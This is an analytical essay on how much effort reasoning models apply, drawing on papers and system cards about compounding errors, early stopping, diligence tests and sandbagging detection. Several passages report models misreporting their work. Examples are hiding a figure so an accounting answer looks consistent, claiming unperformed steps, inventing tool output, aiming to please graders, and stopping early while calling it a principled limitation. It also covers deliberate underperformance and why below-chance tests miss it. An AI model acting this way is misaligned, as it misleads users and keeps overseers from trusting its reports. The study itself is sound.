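Their explanation starts with a model that makes independent guesses and recognises a right answer when it finds one. Its chance of failure shrinks with every guess. If 90% of its guesses are wrong, it fails 35% of the time with ten guesses and 1.5% of the time with forty. But if the model can't tell a right guess from a wrong one, the extra guesses are wasted because it has no reason to prefer the fortieth to the first. Whether a model can benefit from more thinking therefore depends partly on whether it can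 check its own answers.

Setlur and colleagues tested this with a small Llama model on two tasks. In Countdown, the player combines a set of numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check, and the model was better at checking them than at finding them. After reinforcement learning with limits of 512 to 1,024 tokens, its results kept improving when it was given 8 to 16 times as many tokens. The other task was multiplying long numbers, where the model rarely checked its work and 16 times as many tokens raised accuracy by two percentage points at most. The team then trained the same starting model on worked multiplications that included checks and repeated the reinforcement learning, after which longer reasoning helped. Whether the model benefited from longer reasoning therefore depended on a skill it could learn, though the worked examples may have taught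 it some multiplication as well as checking.

The length limit in training also affected when the model stopped. A model trained with a 4,000-token limit did best at that length, but it learned to end its reasoning early with wrong answers and gained nothing between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. A model trained with an 8,000-token limit gained much more from extra length. The experiment did not penalize token use, but attempts that needed more than 4,000 tokens received no reward, which was enough to teach the model to stop too soon. This is better evidence for the disposition explanation than the comparison by Aggarwal and Welleck, whose model had been instructed about length.

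Training on failed attempts can make a model reason for longer. When training makes a wrong attempt less likely, it also makes the end marker at that point less likely, so the model is more likely to continue, for example with another check. Setlur and colleagues combined this effect with gradual increases in problem difficulty and length limit to train a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 was 43.8%, up from 35.5% before this training. They never trained it beyond 16,000 tokens, but its accuracy kept improving when it was allowed up to 32,000. The extra length helped more than adding "Wait" two to eight times.

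The share of problems it solved at least once in 32 tries rose much less, from 65.2% to 67.2%. The original model could already solve most of these problems occasionally, so the training mainly made it more reliable. That fits insufficient effort better than a lack of mathematical knowledge, but as with any retraining, it is only indirect evidence about the original model.

### Errors that add up over many steps

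More reasoning also gives a model more chances to make a mistake. As with the moves in the Tower of Hanoi, if errors are independent and the model never corrects one, its chance of completing *t* steps is *p*^*t*, where *p* is its accuracy per step. With 99.9% accuracy per step, all of 1,000 steps succeed about 37% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the longest task a model completes with probability *s*:

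*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

Small improvements in accuracy per step make a large difference:

| Accuracy per step | Chance of 1,000 correct steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 90% | 6,931 |

Sinha and colleagues measured how far real models depart from these assumptions. They gave models a dictionary that paired short words with numbers, told them which words to look up, and had them keep a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. When models answered without reasoning, all but the smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct by the fifteenth turn.

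The error rate rose as the task went on, partly because the models copied the pattern of their own mistakes. The team showed this by inserting wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more often the models made a new one at turn 100. Larger models coped better with a long record but were no less affected by errors in it. The Qwen3 reasoning models were not affected by earlier errors, even when every previous answer was wrong. They worked out each turn afresh, without referring to their previous answers.

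Reasoning also let models complete more steps in a single response. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without reasoning, while R1 completed over 100. With at least 80% accuracy, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the simple formula held, GPT-5's result would imply about 99.99% accuracy per step. All these models date from 2025, and later ones may complete many more steps.

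Accumulated errors don't always show inability, because the model may be able to catch them. Suppose a model is 99.9% accurate per step and a check would find and fix nine errors out of ten. Checking every step would raise its accuracy to 99.99% per step and its chance of completing 1,000 steps from 37% to 90%, while using perhaps twice as many tokens. If the model has room for those checks and doesn't make them, it is putting in too little effort. But extra effort won't help if its checks miss the same errors as its first attempt. In the running-total task, asking non-reasoning models to verify their answers did not fully stop the spread of errors, and majority voting only slightly increased the number of steps completed.

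### Beliefs about beliefs, and pictures

On some tasks, longer reasoning appears to make models worse. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. The hardest of its three tests, HiToM, uses stories in which people move objects and sometimes deceive each other. The questions involve up to four levels of nested belief, such as "Where does Emma think Owen thinks the pumpkin is?" OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% on HiToM at its lowest effort level and 69.3% at its highest. On the two easier tests, effort made almost no difference.

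R1's wrong answers on HiToM were mostly very long, with lengths peaking at 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Qwen3-8B scored 48.1% when it reasoned freely, but 70.6% when Gong and colleagues stopped its reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer. They conclude that too much deliberation leads the models away from correct first impressions.

The length limit may be a simpler explanation. The team capped output at 2,048 tokens for every model that allowed it. At about four characters per token, the cap is roughly 8,200 characters, which is where R1's errors are concentrated. Many of the long wrong answers may be responses that were cut off before reaching an answer. Ending the reasoning at 1,500 tokens would prevent this by leaving room for the answer. If the cap also applied to o3, whose hidden reasoning counts towards such limits, higher effort would have caused more truncated responses. OpenAI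 recommends reserving 25,000 tokens, about twelve times the cap.

The team also removed the list of possible answers from HiToM, and R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1%. With the list, R1 tended to look for a justification for each option instead of following the story. Qwen3-8B, run without reasoning, did slightly worse when the list was removed. Truncation may also have lowered R1's score with the list, since checking up to 15 options takes a lot of text. But even with enough room, using more tokens to defend the options is unlikely to help much. In the teamwork tests by Wu, Pappu and colleagues, all six models gave in to bad deals more often at high effort, which is firmer evidence that more reasoning can do harm.

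On visual tasks, the limit can instead be the model's internal representation of the image. If that representation leaves out a detail, the model can't restore it by writing more about the image.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models of mid-2026 on 85 puzzles of this kind, such as counting the separate regions in a drawing, with each model at its highest effort setting. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved nine (about 11%), while three people averaged 96%. Because each model ran at only one setting, the test can't show how much effort helped, but even at the highest setting every model failed most of the puzzles.

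*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual questions. Errors of perception made up 53%, faulty inferences about things not directly visible 41%, and errors of abstract reasoning only 5%. The most common single error, at 21%, was missing a decisive visual cue. A model that misses a cue can find it by looking again only if its representation contains the cue or it has a tool for enlarging part of the picture. Some missed cues may therefore be failures to look carefully rather than failures to see, but these results don't show which.

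### Whether models notice that they are failing

A model that could tell when it was failing could either work harder or give up. Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Knowing When to Quit: Diagnosing and Training LLMs to Abort Futile Reasoning*, giving five open models Countdown puzzles with three to eight numbers. Without special instructions, the models almost never gave up, even though the smallest, Qwen3-8B, got more than 65% of the largest puzzles wrong. When a prompt encouraged the models to admit that a puzzle was beyond them, they still attempted over 80% of the hardest puzzles they couldn't solve.

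In 57% to 68% of the failures, the model presented a solution that looked coherent but contained an error, such as bad arithmetic or a number used twice. In another 30% to 40% it kept proposing new attempts without end. In the paper's main example, R1 had to make 0.3 from 1, 5, 6, 8 and 9. It offered an expression that equals 0.6 and claimed that it equals 0.3. Guan and colleagues write that it should have said it could not reach the target. But the puzzle has a solution:

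9/5 − (8 + 1)/6 = 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.3

R1 was right not to declare the puzzle impossible, but it should have kept looking instead of accepting a false answer. The example also shows a weakness in the study's labels, which count a problem as unsolvable for a model if the model gets it right in half or fewer of several attempts. A model that solves such a problem 40% of the time has good reason to try, especially if the user can check the answer.

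These models rarely gave up, but a model also stops searching when it accepts a wrong answer. In Countdown, one line of arithmetic can expose a false solution, and Setlur and colleagues found that even a small model was better at checking solutions than at finding them. The models could probably have caught at least some of these errors.

Training may explain why models don't admit that they can't solve a problem. The basic reward for right answers scores a refusal the same as a wrong answer, so guessing never scores worse than refusing. Guan and colleagues trained two Qwen models with +1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If a model has a chance *p* of being right, answering earns 2*p* − 1 on average, which beats refusing only when *p* is above one half. They also turned failed attempts into examples of refusal. The share of unsolved problems on which the models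 gave a wrong answer instead of refusing fell from 65.5% to 7.0% for the smaller model and from 78.6% to 1.0% for the larger, while accuracy held up. The models may partly have learned that puzzles with more numbers are harder, but they evidently had some usable information about their chances.

Agents have similar trouble judging a task while they work on it. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded complete runs by five leading models on box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software repairs and warehouse management. The study then replayed each run, stopping after every turn to ask the same model how much more budget it needed. The model could give a range or say the task was impossible.

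For all 20 combinations of model and task, estimates of the remaining work were more often too low than too high. On runs that would fail, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and they mostly reported failure only in the last fifth. On the search questions, three of the five models never correctly flagged a failing run. Models that solved more tasks were only slightly better at judging feasibility, with a correlation of about 0.35. In these runs, underestimating the remaining work mostly led agents to continue with tasks they were going to fail, though it could also lead an agent to stop too soon if it predicts that it is nearly finished. Ending a run when the model declared the task impossible cut token use on failed runs by 28% to 64% and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points.

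Lin and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model to make these forecasts. Its accuracy at predicting whether a task was feasible rose from 25.5% to about 90%, and they conclude that the model already had this ability before training. The result may not support that conclusion, because if most of the test runs failed, a model could score about 90% just by learning to answer "impossible". The model's forecasts of the remaining budget improved much less. Even after further training, the range it predicted contained the true figure at most 47% of the time.

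### A signal of being finished

What a model says about its progress may not reflect everything it has computed. Huang and colleagues looked for a signal of being finished in the probabilities that a model assigns to its own tokens. For a partial trace of *k* tokens, they average the logarithms of these probabilities:

Φ = (1/*k*) × Σ log P(token *i* | the question and all earlier tokens)

A trace has a high Φ if the model assigned it high probability throughout. The researchers had the model extend several partial traces at once, kept those with the highest Φ, and accepted a trace when the end marker appeared among the leading candidates. On 100 problems from MATH500, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 solved 84% with ordinary sampling and 92% with this search. The average response was also shorter with the search, at 2,609 tokens instead of 3,419.

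When the end marker appeared on one of these high-confidence traces, it usually ranked first by Φ among the candidates, even though its next-token probability could be fairly low. Ordinary sampling uses only next-token probabilities, so it often continues when it could have stopped. When the search ranked traces by the next token alone and accepted any end marker, accuracy fell to 79%. Huang and colleagues built a faster version called SAGE, which extends traces one step at a time, and trained models on the shorter traces it found. They report higher accuracy and shorter traces on six mathematics tests.

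The search also compares several traces and chooses between them, so the gain in accuracy doesn't come only from stopping at a better point. The token counts leave out the traces it discards. The signal indicates that the model has finished, but a model can be confident in a wrong answer. Nobody has shown that the same measure can be used to make a model continue on a problem it is about to get wrong.

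Still, the result weakens the claim that models lack information about when to stop. Together with the studies that predicted success or remaining length from a model's activations, it suggests that a model can contain useful information about its progress without using it to decide when to stop or to make forecasts. When a model doesn't detect that more work is needed, it may be failing to use information it has already computed, which training might fix.

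### When forced continuation doesn't help

The experiments above suggest that a model may be capable of solving a problem even if it was made to continue and still failed. The extra tokens may only copy the first solution. Independent attempts or a different prompt may work better with the same token budget. A higher effort setting changes the model's approach from the beginning, whereas "Wait" is added after the model has settled on an answer. In the DeepSWE runs, GPT-5.6 Luna almost never solved a failed task on a second attempt at low effort, but it solved over half of those tasks at xhigh.

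Average accuracy can also hide successes. Suppose a model starts with accuracy *p*, and being made to continue repairs a share *a* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *b* of its right ones. Its new accuracy is

*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

With *p* = 0.8, *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.05, accuracy stays at exactly 80%. Continuing corrects one in five wrong answers, but the model also abandons an equal number of right answers because it can't tell that they are right. An experimenter who looked only at the average would conclude that continuing had no effect.

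A fair test would therefore track each problem separately and count changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong. It would use several ways of making the model work longer, including a higher effort setting, a general request to check the answer by another method, and a trained continuation token as well as "Wait". The experimenter would assign these at random, apply them to both right and wrong answers, and leave enough room for the final answer. Each problem would need many attempts, because the original gain from budget forcing was two problems. For comparison, the model should also spend the same number of tokens on independent attempts.

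The experimenter would also have to read the traces to see whether the model had done anything new, such as trying another method or testing a calculation it had skipped. If it had only repeated itself, the result would be weak evidence of what it could do with real effort. To find out whether the model can recognise its mistakes, the experimenter could show it its own answers one at a time, some right and some wrong, and ask it to judge each. R1 could pick the right one of two answers on the radio puzzles, which is encouraging, but comparing two answers is easier than recognising that a single answer is wrong.

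If a model tried new approaches under several of these methods and still failed, inability would be the best explanation, at least for that model and budget. The multiplication experiment is a reason not to generalize further, because sixteen times as many tokens barely helped the small Llama model until it was trained to check its work.

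## Shortcuts on hard tasks and whether the model admits them

A model that stops working early still has to give the user something, and what it gives may look like finished work. A model takes a shortcut when it replaces the work the user asked for with something easier that looks like it, as R1 did with its "penne" answer to the word puzzle in the first section. Other shortcuts include guessing what code does from the names in it, asserting a step of a proof without deriving it, and declaring a task done when part of it is missing. Copying the official fix from a project's history, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did at higher effort, is also a shortcut.

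Shortcuts matter to users because they hide the model's failure. When a model gives a confident wrong answer instead of admitting it couldn't solve the problem, the user has no reason to raise the effort setting or ask another model.

### Four tests of diligence

A system card is a report on a model's testing that the developer publishes when releasing the model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) describes four tests of what the company calls diligence.

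One test uses small codebases that mislead a reader who guesses. Suppose a function sets a time limit but silently reduces anything above 30 seconds to 30, and another part of the program calls it with 120. A model asked for the resulting limit can guess 120 from the names, or it can follow the value through several files and find that it is 30. Opus 4.8 was the first Claude model to get every question of this kind right. The next best, Opus 4.7, was wrong 25% of the time.

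Anthropic calls the wrong answers lazy investigations. That is a reasonable guess, but the scores alone don't establish it, because Opus 4.7 might have read the files and lost track of the value. An experimenter could test this by asking Opus 4.7 the same questions again with an instruction to read every function the value passes through. If the errors disappeared, they would have been cases of insufficient effort.

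Another test gives the model some data and asks for a number, such as an average. A few of the data points are broken, and the existing code handles them badly, for example by counting a failed measurement as zero. If nine readings are 20 and the tenth is broken, the code reports an average of 18 when it should be 20. The model has to notice the problem and fix it before reporting the number. In some versions, the model has to write the code itself. According to Anthropic, models most often fail by noticing that the logic is questionable and reporting the result anyway. Opus 4.5 did this especially often, while Opus 4.8 never reported a false number.

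The summary test measures whether a model admits that work is unfinished. Anthropic gives the model a record of a coding session that went partly wrong. Some tests may still fail, a requested feature may be missing, or the agent may have made a design decision that nobody approved. The user then asks for a summary, sometimes neutrally and sometimes with praise such as "Looks like you did a great job!", but never asks whether anything went wrong. Opus 4.8 left out the important failures 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at that point. Anthropic describes this as a fivefold drop, though 27.6% is about 7.5 times 3.7%.

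The last test concerns a command-line tool that the model didn't see in training. In one version, the model can't look anything up and should admit that it doesn't know the exact command. In the other, the user shares a colleague's slightly wrong example, which the model could check with its tools before confirming. Opus 4.8 was nearly perfect on both, a more than tenfold improvement over Opus 4.7.

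In a related test in the same report, Anthropic asked models to run code, read a file or query a database without giving them a tool for doing so. A model that invents the output instead of saying that it has no such tool looks dishonest. Opus 4.8 did best of the models tested on 500 such requests. It did slightly worse than Opus 4.7 on 500 other requests that referred to something missing, such as a file the user hadn't attached, but the difference was within the margin of error.

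### How far to trust the scores

Anthropic calls the four diligence tests relatively simple "toy" evaluations. They are short, and the company expects these failures mostly in long sessions, so a perfect score is weak evidence of how an agent behaves after hours of work. A model that passes 100 tests out of 100 could also still have a true failure rate as high as about 3%.

The summary test is also limited because Opus 4.8 hadn't done the work it was summarising. Anthropic wrote the earlier part of the session into the model's context. The test therefore measures whether a model reports failures in a record it reads, and could miss a model that describes its own shortcuts favourably.

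There is also some evidence that Claude is more thorough when it recognises a test. Researchers at Anthropic took an earlier version of Opus 4.8, suppressed the patterns of internal activity associated with recognising a test, and ran the model through 200 simulated scenarios. With these patterns suppressed, it left out important facts more often. In the scenarios with the largest changes, it frequently identified a concern in its reasoning and then ignored it in its final response. However, the suppression also made the model's output worse in general, and suppressing unrelated patterns had a smaller effect in the same direction. Anthropic therefore tentatively concludes only that recognising a test may make the model modestly more honest and thorough. If so, the diligence tests somewhat overstate how diligent the model is when it doesn't recognise a test.

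When Anthropic compared Opus 4.8 with human researchers on ordinary research work, it described five examples of the model's shortcomings. It labelled two of them "cheap verification skipped" and two others "fabrication".

### When a lack of ability becomes a lack of care

Anthropic includes these tests in its assessment of alignment, which covers whether a model behaves as its developers and users want, rather than in its assessment of capabilities. It argues that some failures that once showed a lack of ability are now better seen as failures of alignment. For example, a model may not mention a fact that would have changed the user's mind. Early versions of Claude didn't notice such facts, but recent versions increasingly notice them and still leave them out. Anthropic suggests that the model may be too focused on its immediate task, or that changing course would be inconvenient.

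The flawed-data test fits this argument well, since the models that failed it usually noticed the questionable logic. The misleading codebases fit it less well. A model that guesses 120 seconds never learns about the cap, so it isn't withholding anything. At most, it fails to check when it should have known to. The omissions in the summary test fit either reading, because the scores don't distinguish a model that noticed the failing tests and left them out from one that missed them in a long record.

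One could object that a model can notice something without understanding that it matters. It may write "this treats missing values as zero" halfway through its reasoning, then lose track of this by the time it writes the answer. The previous section described several models that contained useful information about their own progress but didn't use it. Such a lapse would be a limit of capability, even if it looked careless.

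After the model reports the average, an experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by asking whether anything about the data makes the number unreliable. If the model immediately describes the broken readings, it had the information and could see that it was relevant, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain why it didn't mention them earlier. If it has to search for an answer, or finds nothing, inability becomes more likely. Because the question itself is a hint, the experimenter should also ask it about clean data and count how often the model invents a problem.

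A developer that classifies the failure as a lack of ability will wait for a stronger model. But if the stronger model is just as prone to passing over problems, it will do so in work that is harder for people to check.

### Stopping early and calling it a principle

Anthropic gave versions of Opus 4.8 to staff and outside pilot users before releasing it. One theme in their informal feedback was that the model hesitated too much and stopped early. It often paused mid-task to ask unnecessary questions. It also had what Anthropic calls a strange recurring habit of telling users to go to bed. Anthropic says that none of the feedback was entirely new compared with earlier models, and that some of it didn't match its quantitative measurements.

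Another model made a stronger version of this complaint in a review. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the alignment assessment and access to many of the company's internal discussions, and asked whether the draft was a fair summary. The reviewer found it broadly accurate but listed a few gaps. One was "the model stopping early and framing this as a principled limitation", a pattern that had been prominent internally. The reviewer added that interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model as it works, had reportedly found evidence "suggesting awareness of the shortcut", and that the draft could connect this evidence more clearly with the feedback from pilot users.

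Anthropic gives no example of the pattern, but one might be an agent that has to update 40 files, stops after 12, and explains that it would be irresponsible to continue before a person has reviewed the changes. Sometimes that would be good judgement, but it would be a shortcut if the agent had no such worry and was only making an excuse to stop.

The published interpretability results contain no case of early stopping. The closest material is a pattern that Anthropic calls "knowing dishonesty". Its researchers broke the model's internal activity into features, each of which tends to become active for a particular concept. When a user asked Opus 4.8 to describe an image that wasn't there, the model invented a description. A feature for missing attachments was active as it did so, but its reasoning never mentioned that the image was missing. In another case, a feature for things that are "not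 legitimate" became active as the model dropped a correct claim because the user had pushed back.

These cases suggest that the model can detect a problem with its answer and still give that answer. They don't show that this happens when it stops reasoning early. A label such as "missing attachment" is the researchers' summary of when a feature becomes active. The feature could respond to attachments in general rather than represent a belief that this one is missing. Anthropic says the dishonesty wasn't necessarily strategic.

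Anthropic also looked for unspoken thoughts about graders, the programs or models that score attempts in training. It used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into short descriptions. In around 5% of the training episodes it sampled, the tool indicated that the model was thinking about a grader although neither the task nor the model's writing had mentioned one. In about 0.5% of all sampled episodes, the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to please the grader rather than to do the task. A model that aims to please a grader has a motive for shortcuts, since its work only needs to look finished. But Anthropic doesn't trust the tool to give precise rates, and these results don't concern stopping early either.

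The evidence that a model stopped early and presented this as a matter of principle is therefore thin. It consists of one model's summary of internal discussions about a finding that Anthropic didn't publish. Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable", so the pattern is unlikely to be invented, but outsiders can't tell how often it occurred or how clearly the internal evidence suggested that the model knew it was taking a shortcut.

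Someone without access to the model's internals could test for the pattern by giving an agent the same kind of job at several lengths, such as 12, 40 and 100 files, and recording where it stops and what reason it gives. A real concern about unreviewed changes should depend on how risky the changes are. If the agent finishes the 12-file job without raising that concern, but raises it around the twelfth file of the longer jobs when the changes are no riskier, it is probably stopping because of the length of the work.

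### Results for later models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, repeats the flawed-data test. Opus 5 found the problem every time, as Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5 had. It also scored almost perfectly on a new version of the test with an unfamiliar command-line tool.

In the new "lazy investigation" test, a computing job has failed, and the evidence could mislead a hasty investigator into taking a healthy machine out of service. The test isn't comparable with the earlier one of the same name. Opus 5 was the first Claude model to get every case right. But the right response is always to leave the machine alone, so a model that never took any action would also get full marks. Anthropic acknowledges this, and says Opus 4.7 did better than Mythos 5 because it was more hesitant, not more thorough.

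On the summary test, the marketing agency Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that Claude Fable 5, released in June, gave dishonest summaries 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. That would put Fable 5 close to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also runs a broader audit that measures how well a model admits its shortcuts. One model plays the users and tools in about 3,200 simulated sessions, and another scores the results. One score covers failure to disclose "bad or lazy behavior" from earlier in a session, and another covers false claims that a task is complete or verified. Anthropic reports large gains in disclosure for Opus 5, though the model's confessions are sometimes so dramatic that they distract from the work.

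Outside pilot users of Opus 5 still complained to Anthropic that it did less than they had asked, by investigating too little or not fully carrying out instructions. They also said that it overthought some problems and did worse at higher effort. Anthropic's staff saw it recheck answers, especially at the higher effort settings.

A shortcut can also pass from one model to another when an agent gives parts of a job to other agents, called subagents, and combines their reports. When Mythos 5 reviewed a draft of the Opus 5 assessment for Anthropic, it pointed out internal reports and early measurements suggesting that Opus 5 could pass on subagents' claims to the user without checking them. If a subagent says that all the tests pass and Opus 5 repeats this, neither has lied about what it did, but the user receives an assurance that no one verified. Anthropic said it would study such settings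 in future.

By September, the diligence tests no longer had their own sections. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It reports that the model is less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it has finished a task. But the model was less honest under pressure than recent models, more often following instructions to assert something it knew was false when it judged the falsehood mostly harmless. Anthropic concedes that its audit has relatively thin coverage of very long tasks and of groups of agents working together. Shortcuts are hardest for users to spot in those settings.

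For Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, the available evidence is about judgement more than diligence. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, includes a passage from Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams of biologists worked with the model. Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing papers with only a shallow connection to the problem. The model may have taken a shortcut by citing papers because their titles sounded relevant, or it may have read them and misjudged their importance. The exercise doesn't show which.

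### Guesses presented as mathematics

In mathematics, a grader can often check the final answer but not the argument for it, which leaves room for shortcuts in the argument. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) found that the models it tested sometimes used subtly illogical reasoning on hard competition problems to make a speculative answer look proven. The paper calls these "unfaithful illogical shortcuts".

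Anthropic found the same behaviour in 2026 when it reviewed the training of Opus 5. It used other models to summarise about 1.5 million training episodes and look for recurring problems. The clearest problem was that the model tended to state final answers with more confidence than its reasoning supported, sometimes claiming to have carried out steps that don't appear in the reasoning. Most of these cases involved mathematics.

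In one case, the model saw a multiple-choice puzzle about folding a flat pattern into a cube. In its very short reasoning, it remarked that this was a classic problem, asked itself whether the answer was "commonly B", and settled on B because it didn't have a clearer picture of the pattern. Although it had not worked through the options, it told the user that the diagonals on the faces must meet when the cube is folded and that only one option keeps them consistent.

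In this case the model clearly gave a false account, but it is less clear that it made too little effort. It may have been unable to make out the pattern, in which case more reasoning would not have helped, as with the visual puzzles in the previous section. Failing to say that it was guessing is a separate fault from low effort, and either can occur without the other.

Another case leaves less room for doubt. Anthropic found it while monitoring the use of Opus 5, and says that cases at least this serious occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. The model had to answer a multiple-choice question in accounting, and calculated

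5,700 − 2,400 = 3,300

This wasn't among the options, so the model guessed which answer the question's writer had in mind and chose $3,600. In its reasoning, it noted that showing 2,400 would make its choice look inconsistent, and decided to leave that figure out. The user saw the formula followed by "≈ $3,600", as though the formula gave that result.

The training episodes contained smaller shortcuts too. On a programming problem, Opus 5 wrote "Check sample 1 quickly mentally: trust." and submitted its program without running it. When estimating how likely some code was to compile, it repeatedly arrived at 0.85 in its reasoning but answered 0.82 without explanation. Anthropic also found episodes in which the model invented the output of a program it hadn't run, or blamed a visible defect on its environment and declared the task finished.

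The basic reward for right answers helps to explain such behaviour, because a lucky guess earns as much as a careful derivation. With four options, a guess earns 0.25 on average. Suppose training also subtracts 0.1 for every 1,000 tokens, as in the earlier example, and that a careful derivation takes 3,000 tokens and has a 50% chance of success. A 50-token guess then earns 0.245 on average, while the derivation earns 0.20. Anthropic hasn't said that it uses such a penalty, but even without one, a model earns nothing extra for admitting that it guessed.

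During the training of Opus 4.8, Anthropic found that in roughly 0.1% of episodes the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. Some of these episodes ended with an answer that the model had never derived, or that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong. Anthropic considers this the most concerning trend in that model's training because it may mean that the model prioritizes appearing to succeed over succeeding. It did not find that this led to more bad behaviour in the finished model.

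### When low effort is dishonest

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug and run all ten of a project's test files. The agent writes a fix, runs two of the files and stops. Whether it has been dishonest depends on what it knows and what it tells the user:

| Case | What the agent knows | What it tells the user |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | It ran two of ten files | "I ran two of the ten test files, and both passed" |
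| Unnoticed | It believes that there are only two files | "All the tests pass" |
| Noticed and unmentioned | It ran two of ten files | "The fix works" |
| Deliberate and concealed | It could run all ten and means to do less | "This is the best I can do" |

An agent that discloses the gap may still have done poor work, but it hasn't misled the user, who can ask for the other eight files. The agent also has to disclose why it stopped. If it presents stopping early as a safety principle when safety played no part, the user knows what is missing but will draw the wrong conclusion about whether the agent could continue.

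The agent that overlooked eight files was careless but did not lie, because it believed its false statement that "all the tests pass". It should have listed the files before writing that, and its sincerity doesn't help a user who relies on the statement. R1's "penne" answer looks different, because R1 had just given up in its reasoning.

The agent that noticed the gap and said nothing is the most disputed case, because "the fix works" may well be true and no report can mention everything. A useful test is whether the user would act differently if they knew. Someone about to release the software would want to know that eight test files haven't run, so leaving this out misleads them even if the rest of the report is accurate. Leaving out a skipped spelling check on a comment matters less. By the same test, the accounting answer was dishonest, because the model left out a figure to hide the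 inconsistency from the user. The 0.82 was less serious, since little is likely to depend on the difference between 0.82 and 0.85.

Outsiders have trouble telling whether a model missed a problem or noticed it and didn't mention it, because the user may receive the same report either way. A reasoning trace can help when it's available, as it did with the cube and the accounting question, but a model may also register a problem without writing it down. Anthropic examined a training task in which an early version of Opus 5 was auditing expenses and saw that it was about to count one receipt twice. In its written reasoning, the model decided to include both charges and mention the overlap. At the same moment, the tool that puts internal activity into words produced phrases such as "the grader likely won't care". The final report gave the doubled total without mentioning the overlap, so anyone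 who read only the report would have taken the error for an oversight.

Sandbagging is deliberate, concealed underperformance. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, prohibits it. The version published in January 2026 allows Claude to decline a task or help with only part of it, but treats handing over a watered-down result while pretending otherwise as a form of dishonesty. In its audits, Anthropic applies a stricter standard and counts it against Claude if it fails to mention its own lazy behaviour, whether or not it meant to deceive.

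A model doesn't need to report small shortcuts that the user would expect. A person who summarises a report for a colleague doesn't list the paragraphs they skimmed, and a user who has chosen low effort has already accepted some corner-cutting. But this doesn't excuse a model that claims to have done something it didn't do, and admitting a skipped step usually takes one sentence. A user who picks low effort to save money especially needs that sentence, because it tells them when to pay for more.

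### Testing for deliberate underperformance

Developers worry about sandbagging mainly in tests of dangerous abilities, where a model could avoid new restrictions by appearing weak. Anthropic checked for it in 780 transcripts from such tests of Opus 4.8 and a version of it without safeguards. Mythos Preview scored each transcript for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or unhelpfulness, and a researcher read the five randomly sampled transcripts that scored above a low threshold. None of the five showed clear signs of deliberate sandbagging. In four, the model was struggling with conflicting demands in a task that was impossible if read strictly. In one of those four, it reasoned that a grader could check one part of the task more easily than another, and favoured that part. In the fifth, it filled a file with one line repeated hundreds of times, then corrected itself.

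In a similar check of 850 Opus 5 transcripts, 18 stood out. In 16 of those, Anthropic found that the model had seen a way to get a higher score and turned it down because that would have been gaming the test. The model was being honest, so choosing to score lower isn't always sandbagging.

Both checks depend on a model recognising sandbagging from a transcript. They would probably catch a model that wrote about its intention to sandbag, but might miss one that made plausible mistakes. In the experiment by Kane and colleagues, a model trained to skip items looked the same as an ordinary model in behavioural tests.

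Neuropsychologists face a similar problem with people who may be pretending to have lost their memory. Sometimes they show the person a series of pictures and then, for each one, ask which of two pictures the person saw before. Someone who remembers nothing will be right about half the time by guessing. Someone who is right much less than half the time probably recognised many of the pictures and avoided choosing them. On 100 questions, a person who is only guessing has about a 0.2% chance of getting 35 or fewer right, so a score that low is strong evidence of deliberate failure.

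The same reasoning applies to a model answering multiple-choice questions, and it distinguishes sandbagging from ordinary low effort. A model that skims a question and guesses will score at chance or somewhat above it. It can't reliably score below chance unless something steers it away from the right answers.

The method misses most ways of underperforming, however. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *a* of two-option questions and guesses the rest. It deliberately gives the wrong answer to a share *s* of the questions it knows. Its expected score is

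*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)/2 = 1/2 + *a*(1/2 − *s*)

The score falls below one half only if *s* is greater than one half, so the model has to spoil more than half of the answers it knows. With *a* = 0.9, the results are:

| Share of known answers spoiled | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 30% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 23% |
| 100% | 5% |

A model that spoils 30% of its known answers drops from 95% to 68%. That is a large loss, but the score is still well above chance, and the model looks like a weaker one. The method works even less well with more options. With *m* options, a model must spoil more than 1 − 1/*m* of its known answers before its score falls below chance. For the four options usual in tests of AI models, that is more than three quarters.

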